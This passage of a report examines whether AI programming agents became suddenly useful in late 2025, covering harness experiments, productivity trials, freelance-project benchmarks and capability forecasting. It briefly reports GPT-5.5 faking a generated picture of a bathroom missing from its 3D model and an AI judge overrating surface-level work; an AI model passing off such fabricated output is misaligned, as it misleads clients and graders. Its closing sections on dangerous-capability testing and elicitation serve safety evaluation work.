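| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 67.8%, $3.31 | 69.4%, $1.11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 128B | 68.6%, $3.14 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 45.4%, $1.72 |

The planning aid nearly doubled the smallest model's success rate. Without it, 69% of that model's runs ended before any edit was made, compared with 28% with it. Runs by the largest Nemotron and the Mistral model rarely ended early, so planning did not improve their accuracy, but it cut their costs by about 30%, mostly by reducing repeated checks after an edit.

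The special tools also helped the smallest model, which often tried to use them even after the researchers had removed them. The largest Nemotron did slightly better without them, at less than half the cost, because it could combine several operations in one command. The Mistral model, which was about as strong overall, did much worse without them on these problems but better without them on a second test made up of command-line tasks. The value of a tool therefore depends on how capable the model is, what it is used to and what the task requires.

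Fan and colleagues also varied how much text the model could take in at once. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, shortening the record of earlier work raised the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 35.7 points, because most runs without it reached the limit. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, it raised the rate by only 2.7 points. Better handling of long records could therefore produce a large jump for models with a short limit but hardly help later models with a longer one.

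Starace found an exception to the apparent pattern that harnesses matter less as models improve. He tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants whose questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Among the three Claude models, Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between its best and worst harness on the harder questions, at 28 points. Before running the experiment, Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the harness.

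That figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest harness also had different web tools from the other two, and Starace had switched off the models' reasoning. The better harnesses split the work into planning and execution, which may have replaced some of the reasoning the model would normally do itself. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a strong model no longer needs a good harness.

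### The natural experiment of late 2025

Claude Code was nine months old when Opus 4.5 made it dependable for users such as Willison. It already had the loop and the basic tools, so those alone can't explain a change in November. Willison also found that Codex, a separate harness from another company, became dependable at about the same time, again with new models. Better models are a simpler explanation than both harnesses happening to improve in the same few weeks.

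When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it also changed the product around the model. It gave Claude Code a revised planning mode, which asks the user clarifying questions and then writes a plan the user can edit. It relaxed subscribers' usage limits for Opus and cut the price by two thirds. A programmer who updated Claude Code that week got all these changes at once, and so could not tell which had made the work go better.

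Liu and Han ran part of the experiment needed to separate these causes. They ran Opus 5, a 2026 model, in the version of Claude Code from 1 September 2025, almost three months before Opus 4.5 came out. Opus 5 solved 34 of the 45 hard problems there, and 36, 35 and 35 in a version about a year newer. The old version also cost less than half as much per attempt, partly because it left the model's extended reasoning off by default. So the much later model did almost as well with tools from before the reported jump, at least on well-defined bug fixes.

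With only 45 problems, this test could miss a difference of several points. A strong model may also do well in a harness that would hold back a weaker one. Running Sonnet 4.5 in both versions of Claude Code would better test whether changes to the tool could have made the older models dependable.

Another way to isolate the harness's effect is to test successive releases of it with the same model. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues did this in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), using Qwen Code, an open-source harness from Alibaba. They could not include Claude Code because its source code is not public. They tested 35 releases published between August 2025 and February 2026, running each one twice on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified.

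The share of problems solved averaged 30.5% and had no statistically significant trend. One of the early releases had the highest score, 39%. The average number of tokens per problem rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. The standing instructions grew by about 8%, and the model took 18% more turns. The two increases compound because the harness resends the instructions and the record at every turn.

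The experiment could have missed small gains. Repeating a run changed the outcome on about 12% of the problems, which implies a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way for each release. Each attempt also had a ten-minute limit, which may have penalised later releases for taking more turns. If Alibaba was adapting Qwen Code to newer models, an experiment with one fixed model would also miss that benefit. Still, half a year of rapid development on Qwen Code produced nothing like the change that users of Claude Code described over the same period.

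A single release could noticeably change the cost of running an agent. Token use rose by 52% between two versions released a day apart, with no change in the success rate. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that programmers who complain of a sudden decline after an update usually blame the model, although most of these products update themselves or press users to upgrade. Users can also wrongly credit the model for an improvement, so their reports are better evidence that an agent changed than of which part changed.

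None of these experiments measured how much time a person spends prompting the agent and checking its work. A harness can reduce that time without raising the agent's success rate, much as a chat window made ChatGPT easier to use than the earlier models. In the earlier example of a one-hour task, prompting and checking took 30 minutes, so the agent had to succeed more than half the time to be worth using. If a better planning mode and a clearer display of the edits cut those 30 minutes to 20, the agent would only have to succeed more than a third of the time. An agent that succeeds 45% of the time would go from adding an average of three minutes per task to saving seven, while its benchmark score stayed the same.

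## Do productivity studies and usage figures show a sudden change?

To measure how much time an agent saves once prompting, checking and repairs are counted, researchers have to time people doing real jobs with and without AI. METR has run two such trials, one in early 2025 and another that began in August 2025 (METR, 2026). The second had problems because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

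### A slowdown that felt like a speedup

The first trial gives a baseline from before the reported jump. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

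The researchers measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this using the developers' own estimates. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

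Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also knew their projects very well, which left the AI less to contribute, and the slowdown was greater on tasks they knew better. The same tools might have saved time for developers new to the code.

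Most of the evidence for a jump in late 2025 comes from users' accounts, so it matters that these developers misjudged the effect by about 39 percentage points. But someone who always overrates AI by the same amount would still notice a change from one month to the next. The accounts would be misleading about the change only if users began to overrate AI by more, which is possible when many people are praising a new model.

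### The trial that developers did not want to join

For the second trial, METR recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. Negative numbers in the table mean developers were faster with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
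| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The result for the original group went from a slowdown to a speedup, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes it as essentially unchanged. If these are the usual 95% intervals and the estimates are independent, a difference as large as the one between the first two rows would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. However, both later estimates are consistent with AI having made no difference.

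The later estimates probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time by 5% on seven of them and by 50% on the other three. The average saving is 18.5%. If the developer leaves two of the three tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10.6%.

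The refusals suggest that developers find AI useful, but they don't show that it saves time, since developers in the first trial also liked their tools and were slowed down by them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept tasks without AI. And some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so the hours they recorded were a poor measure of the time a task took. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concludes that recent models cause "material acceleration", but that this kind of trial can no longer measure it reliably.

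Even without these problems, the second trial couldn't show whether the change was sudden, because it began three months before Opus 4.5 came out and its estimates combine work from the whole period. Steady improvement since the spring would fit those estimates as well as a jump in November.

### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI helped them, distinguishing between speed and value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of data in an hour instead of a week, but the display may add little value to the project, and the researcher would never have built it without AI.

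The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. When asked about each year in the same wording, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. The rise from 1.3 to 2 is large and covers the period of the reported jump, but two estimates a year apart can't show whether it was sudden or gradual.

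The answers may also be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they gave the 2025 figure from memory. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven responses that claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see the resulting work in two cases and was confident that both people had overstated the gain.

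### A passing test is not a finished contribution

Developers may gain less than test scores suggest because code can pass a test and still need more work. Epoch AI explains that each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes with one set of tests that the repair should make pass and another that it should not break. Neither set checks whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions or duplicates existing code.

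To find out how many passing solutions were good enough to use, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 changes written by AI and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each AI's approval rate by 68%, which turned a raw rate of 34% into 50%.

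Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted approval rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some rejected changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the original problem.

OpenAI points out that tests may also reject a different working solution, because programmers write them to check one particular change. This seems to have mattered little here. Maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem.

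The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and could not respond to comments, while a human contributor usually gets comments and time to revise. A user who can point out a problem and have the agent fix it may therefore still get a usable change, though this takes some extra time.

METR's study also suggests how an agent could become more useful while its test score barely changed. Between Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. Suppose maintainers would accept half of Sonnet 4.5's passing solutions and 70% of Opus 4.5's. Given the two models' scores of 77.2% and 80.9%, the share of problems with an acceptable solution would rise from 39% to 57%. The 70% is invented, because the study didn't include Opus 4.5. Asking the same maintainers to review Opus 4.5's changes would show whether they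 accept a larger share of its passing solutions.

### Twice as fast on unfamiliar code

A small experiment from June 2026 found a clear gain on a different kind of work, reproducing scientific results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) timed five people as they tried to reproduce results from 20 papers using the original code and data. Each person attempted five papers by hand and five with GPT-5.4 in Codex, in random order. Working by hand took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent. The true ratio is probably higher, because the researchers stopped any attempt that reached three hours, which happened in five of the 25 attempts by hand and none of those with the agent.

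The agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 attempts. It was most useful for installing the right software and getting old code to run, which can take a person hours and teach them little about the paper. However, the study's five participants were also co-authors, and nobody checked the answers against an independent result.

The 19% slowdown in 2025 and the twofold speedup in 2026 don't show a trend, because the developers in the first experiment knew their code better than almost anyone, while the people reproducing papers in the second were seeing theirs for the first time. Nadgir and colleagues also tested agents without human help on a corrected version of CORE-Bench, which has similar tasks. GPT-5, from August 2025, solved 85% of them in Codex, compared with 95% for GPT-5.4. Agents may therefore have been able to save people a lot of time on this work before November 2025.

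### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance work offers a broader measure of whether AI can deliver something a customer would pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test made up of complete freelance projects, including 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and web apps. The test has 240 projects, half of which took a professional more than 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. An AI's score is the percentage of projects that meet this standard.

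The latest scores in the table come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which also lists a score of about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The dates for Claude models are release dates.

| Date | Agent or model | Score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 1 to 39 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 1 to 26 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 1 to 23 |
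| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 1 to 5.3 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% | 1 to 3.8 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 1 to 1.4 |

Results on this measure improved little in the month that changed programming for Willison and Karpathy. Opus 4.5 completed nine projects, compared with five (2.08%) for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.5 still failed to produce work that would satisfy a client on 96% of the projects.

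The later scores look more like steady, rapid growth than a sudden jump. The odds of success show the pace better than percentages do here, because percentages move slowly near zero and near 100. Those odds doubled about every two and a half months over the whole year, and at the same pace between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November. The apparent jump from 21% to 41% in seven weeks comes mostly from comparing an Opus model with one from Anthropic's more powerful Fable line.

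Progress was faster than average between February and June, when the odds doubled about every two months, but the testers had also changed the conditions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newer models worked in Claude Code or Codex, with control of a full desktop computer and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. Some of the gain is therefore due to better elicitation, and running Opus 4.6 under the new conditions would show how much.

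A change of grader could create an even larger false jump. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human reviewers' verdicts on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human reviewers gave it 6.25%, because the judge overrated work that looked good on the surface. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain.

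The Center for AI Safety did not find that longer projects failed more often, though they should if errors compounded at a similar rate in every project. The models still could not do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they could finish some long jobs in minutes. Across such varied work, a model's success seems to depend more on the kind of job than on its length.

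### Counting code, commits and revenue

If programmers suddenly found agents useful, they should have started using them more. We would want weekly or monthly figures for at least several months before and after December 2025 to find a sudden change in use then, but each set of figures below has only one or two data points.

A *commit* is a set of changes that a programmer saves to a project's history. METR estimated in February 2026 that about 4% of commits on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, came from Claude Code, which had launched a year earlier. That figure is consistent with steady growth over the year, but also with ten months of little growth followed by a jump around Christmas.

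Anthropic's own programmers use agents far more heavily. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), the company said in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This increase could have happened without a sudden jump if daily output per engineer had doubled every four to five months from the middle of 2024.

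Revenue is no easier to interpret. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in almost three times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, but that total includes far more than programming agents. A change in accounting can also look like a surge in demand. In September, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that this figure included an upward adjustment to count sales through partners in full.

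Even a detailed series would measure use rather than usefulness, and the amount of code is an especially poor guide to its value. In the trial of early 2025, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of estimated work when they could use AI. They also took 19% longer to finish their tasks, yet measuring productivity by lines per hour actually worked would have shown a gain of about 24%.

More code also means more to review and more that can go wrong. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites similar findings from DORA, a research programme on software delivery, which linked AI use to both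 faster delivery and less stable software. An engineer at Anthropic who contributes 45 times as much code is probably getting more done than in 2024, but not necessarily 45 times as much.

### Slow curves in the wider economy

Figures for the whole economy look much steadier. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI and that the share is rising gradually. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before.

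These figures are compatible with a sudden change among programmers, partly because programmers are a small group. Suppose they make up 3% of employees, and the share of them who use AI every day jumps from 20% to 80% in one month. If the share among all other employees stays at 12%, the national figure rises only from 12.2% to 14.0%, which could just as well be sampling error.

These surveys also miss changes in how heavily businesses use AI. A software company whose programmers occasionally asked a chatbot for help in October 2025 would be counted the same way in January, even if agents were writing most of its code by then. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms already say they use AI, so the firms that agents have changed the most are often already counted, and their heavier use doesn't raise the total.

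Faster programming may also do little for a company's profits. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time needed to release a new feature, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and getting approval. If agents halve the time spent writing code, the feature takes 15% less time to release. If reviewers have more code to read, the gain is smaller. The company also has to pay for the agents, and its competitors can buy the same ones.

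In many other jobs, the models fell well short of what employers need. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on their research group's real work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. If the failures include a wrong number or an unusable chart, somebody still has to find and fix it. The researchers add that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models with particular benchmarks in mind. Scores can therefore rise well before employers notice any benefit.

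Language models may become useful enough to change other occupations months or years after they changed programming. Even if each change is abrupt, the national figures could keep rising gradually, because each would affect only a small share of workers.

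## Could these jumps have been forecast, and what should be assumed about the next?

Usage figures show a jump only after it has happened. To predict one, a forecaster has to estimate both how capable models will be at a given date and how capable they must be before people gain by using them. Forecasts made around 2025 were fairly accurate about capability but included little about when agents would become worth using.

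### Extending a trend

The simplest method is to continue a line through past results. If the best time horizon is now h and doubles every d months, then in m months it will be

h × 2^(m/d)

CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at an MIT research centre that seems to date from 2025, projects progress by assuming that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every seven months. On that trend, models would complete a full day of intellectual work with 50% success in early 2027, and with a higher success rate perhaps in 2028. The first date was about a year too late, since METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 at 50% success passed eight hours in February 2026. At 80% success, the estimate for that model was still only about 70 minutes.

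Some people had expected faster progress. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt recalled reasonably compelling arguments that horizons might already have reached eight hours, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours. The table shows the forecasts someone could have made that August by starting from GPT-5 and using either of the post's doubling times, 210 days for the long run or 135 days for 2025 up to then. It also shows forecasts that start from METR's later, higher estimate for GPT-5, which METR made when it enlarged its set of tasks.

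| Horizon of GPT-5 | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2025 | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 hours (original) | 210 days | 3.3 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 2.3 hours (original) | 135 days | 4.0 hours | 5.9 hours |
| 3.6 hours (revised) | 210 days | 5.1 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 3.6 hours (revised) | 135 days | 6.2 hours | 9.1 hours |
| **METR's estimates** | | 4.8 hours, later 5.3 (Opus 4.5) | about 12 hours (Opus 4.6) |

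The November forecasts were reasonably accurate. The February ones were all too low, but only one falls outside METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and much of the error comes from the starting point. Extending the trend therefore worked fairly well for capability. But a forecaster who had predicted November's horizon exactly would still not have known that Willison would start relying on agents that month.

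A quantity that doubles every four to seven months can change a great deal within a year without a sudden leap. GPT-5 was no great leap, and it disappointed many people. Some took it as a sign that progress was slowing, and they were wrong to expect little from the following months. Karpathy said in October that agents "just don't work", and two months later he handed most of his programming to them.

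Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), well-known sceptics of rapid upheaval, saw the danger of relying on one model's reception. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that readers whom GPT-5 had nudged towards their view might not have understood that view. This was prudent, because a sceptical case based on GPT-5's time horizon would have held for about six months.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, was at the other end of the range. Many readers took the title as a prediction. The authors later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecast's most likely year can be earlier than its median. If someone gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 25%, 2028 12% and 2029 10%, and spreads the rest over later years, the most likely year is 2027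 but the median is in 2029.

So far the scenario in *AI 2027* has held up better than its authors' later calculations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario projected for five months later. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up was below 4% in the most aggressive version of their mathematical model. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. This is not an independent verdict, because the blog's owner, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027*. Two scenarios are also too few to show whether their accuracy came from skill or luck.

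Trends also make it possible to measure how large a surprise was. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws. Someone who had extended the trend would have expected this level of exploitation around November. That is a tolerable error for a forecaster, but a serious one for a security team that had planned to use those seven months for repairs.

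### Predicting large models from small ones

Extending a trend can't predict an ability that no model has yet shown, because the scores so far haven't risen. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for a signal in models that still score at chance. They found that when models are trained on examples of the task, scores start to rise in weaker models than they do with prompting alone, and that with more examples the rise starts in even weaker models.

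They describe the score as a flat line followed by a slope:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss on its original training text, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the ability begins to show. For a model fine-tuned on D examples, they found that E follows

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The procedure is to fine-tune several weak models on different amounts of data, fit the parameters k, α and C to the results, and extrapolate the fitted curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. This predicts the loss at which an untuned model should begin to succeed.

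To test this, the researchers used snapshots saved during the training of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the curve only to the 3-billion-parameter model, which was at or near chance on all four tasks, and checked it against the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions. On every task the prediction fell within 0.1 *nats* of the true point. Loss is measured in nats, and an improvement of 0.1 nats means the model gives the right next token a probability about 10% higher on average.

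They then withheld the better snapshots to see how early the method would have worked.

| Task | How far ahead the prediction worked, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

If a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, that amounts to between six months' and a year's notice. Forecasts can reach much further ahead when smaller models already have some success at a task, and Snell and colleagues cite an OpenAI forecast that reached 1,000 times ahead in compute. Snell and colleagues' own method was also inconsistent on GSM8K, where one prediction failed although another, made with less information, had succeeded.

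The researchers tried it once on a case where nobody knew the answer. Meta's Llama 2 models could solve almost none of APPS, a set of hard programming problems, and the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16%. The curve implied that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. To check this, Meta would have had to train a larger model on the same data. Developers instead improved the data and the training, which the prediction doesn't cover.

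In 2025, *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* extended the idea to SWE-bench, which is much closer to what a programming agent does. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of two models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, from as little as 5% to as much as 44%. The fitted curves explained 95% of the variation for one model and 99% for the other. These figures measure how well each curve matches the model it was fitted to, and a curve with several adjustable constants will often match a short series of points. Predicting the performance of a much larger model in advance is a harder test. With agents, some of the gain may also come from learning how to format tool requests, which a larger model might manage without any training.

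Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask a more practical question. Given a budget for pretraining, how high a score can a developer expect after post-training? They gathered results for some 5,000 open models, tested about 2,400 more, and for each of six tests fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below:

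attainable score = y₀ + H · σ(a + b · log₁₀ compute)

Here y₀ is the floor, H is the height of the rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. For 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition maths.

The researchers fitted the curve to one period's models and checked it on the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. But an error of two points could mean that twice as many models as intended were above the curve, and it doesn't measure how far above they were. The average error over all six tests was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The tests covered only the range of compute used by the earlier models, so they checked whether the curve holds over time, not whether it holds for bigger models.

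It held least well on maths. The researchers estimate that the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training recipe can lift the whole curve. Anyone who had read the first maths curve as a limit on small models would have been badly wrong for that reason, as were those who trusted FLAN's size threshold in 2021.

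Neither of the historical jumps would have been easy to predict in this way. Zhang and colleagues found that base models score close to the attainable limit on tests of knowledge but far below it on maths and on following instructions. A 2021 forecast built on base models would therefore have missed most of the gains from tuning. Programming probably behaves like maths, since reinforcement learning with automatic checks improves both. Even a perfect version of Snell's method would give only the point where a score rises above zero, while the user wants to know when it passes 50% or 98%.

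### Dating a usefulness threshold

The remaining method starts from the user. One decides what horizon would make a model worth using for some kind of work, T, and calculates when the trend will get there:

months to wait = d × log₂(T / h)

Suppose someone in August 2025 thought that agents would become really useful at a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. That is 2.8 doublings from GPT-5's 2.3 hours, which would take about 20 months if horizons double every seven months, or 11 months if they double every four. If eight hours were enough, the wait would be one doubling time shorter.

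| Horizon needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 13 months (August 2026) | 7 months (March 2026) |
| 16 hours | 20 months (March 2027) | 11 months (July 2026) |
| 32 hours | 27 months (October 2027) | 15 months (November 2026) |

If the threshold is 16 hours, the two trends give dates eight months apart. If it could be anywhere from 8 to 32 hours, the dates span eight months on the four-month trend and 14 months on the slower one. Uncertainty about the threshold can therefore widen the range of forecast dates as much as uncertainty about the trend, although forecasters have put far more work into the trend.

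The choice of success rate matters in the same way. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* argues that the 80% horizon is the better guide to how much work one can hand over without review. Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which adds two to two and a half doublings, or eight to 18 months.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, ran into this problem in early 2026 when it tried to forecast the arrival of the "automated coder", an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. The revision shortened the assumed doubling time, but it also cut the horizon such an AI would need from three years to one. No new measurement of a model can show which of those two horizons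 is right, yet the cut alone brings the date forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months, and by about eleven months if it doubles every seven.

By August the group was looking for other methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They prefer to start from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, and to extrapolate the rate at which uplift minus one doubles. Uplift measures usefulness directly, so this method avoids having to guess how much help a given time horizon represents.

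METR's survey of technical workers illustrates the arithmetic, though respondents estimated the change in the value of their work rather than its speed. The median multiplier rose from 1.3 in March 2025 to 2.0 a year later, so the part above one doubled about every seven months. If that continued, the multiplier would reach 4.3 in March 2027, but respondents expected 2.5. Either the growth is about to slow or people underestimate exponential growth even in their own jobs, and two remembered figures aren't enough to tell which. The method also requires someone to decide how much uplift would make engineers dispensable.

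The threshold of late 2025 is known only roughly, even in hindsight. The time horizons of the two models that won Willison over, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, differed by nearly a factor of two, even though he is one person doing one kind of work. Forecasters could better find the threshold in advance by timing people as they prompt an agent and check and repair its work, calculating the success rate at which the agent would start to save them time, and then looking for the model that reaches that rate on the same jobs.

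### Unused ability and safety tests

All three methods apply to jumps that come with a new model, but an overhang could cause a jump without one. If existing models have a lot of unused ability, someone may find a prompt, a tool or a bit of training that suddenly makes it usable. There would be no launch or large training run to warn of it. The discovery might also work on many models at once, including open-weight ones that no developer can withdraw.

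Improving the harness, meaning the loop and tools a model runs with, now adds little compared with moving to the next model, although SWE-bench scores rose sharply when models first got a harness in 2024. METR's professional testers found no measurable gain in time horizon when they moved Opus 4.5 into Claude Code, whereas Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a time horizon more than twice as long. A skilled outsider who spent those months building a better harness would probably have done less well than one who waited for the new model.

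That reply is strongest for work that developers have already tuned their models to do, such as fixing well-described bugs, and weaker for work that has received little effort. On CORE-Bench, for example, one researcher nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score by swapping the harness. Forecasters should expect most overhangs in programming to be modest now, but be less confident about fields where agents are new.

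Even an occasional large gain is a problem for safety tests. A model that fails to break into a network might succeed with different prompts, better tools or a larger token budget, so the testers' best result is only a lower bound on what it can do. To get a tight bound, testers have to work as hard as a determined attacker would. They need to use the best available harness, try more than one, allow plenty of attempts and, if attackers could train the model, fine-tune it on similar tasks. The fine-tuning need not be expensive, since Snell and colleagues got their most useful signals from a few hundred examples.

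Testers also need a margin for progress made before the next round of tests. Suppose some danger begins at a horizon of 16 hours and the next round is six months away. A surprise as large as the one Epoch AI found with Mythos would add another seven months of progress. If horizons double every four months, those 13 months multiply the horizon by 9.5, so the alarm should go off when a model reaches an hour and 40 minutes. If they double every seven months, the threshold rises to nearly four and a half hours. Allowing for a better harness that doubles the horizon would halve both figures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the simulated network Zero Energy every time, and its successor succeeded in every run it completed, which is a reason to set the alarm this early even though many people would find it absurd and it would certainly produce false alarms.

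Anthropic's own thresholds show how hard it is to notice at the time when a model crosses one. The company's risk reports consider whether AI is speeding up AI research to a dangerous degree. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overlooked the possibility that research might speed up substantially well before AI could do all of it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

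### What today's forecasts assume

Forecasts made at the end of 2026 differ by more than a decade, and much of the difference comes from forecasters using different thresholds. They accept broadly the same evidence, above all METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before.

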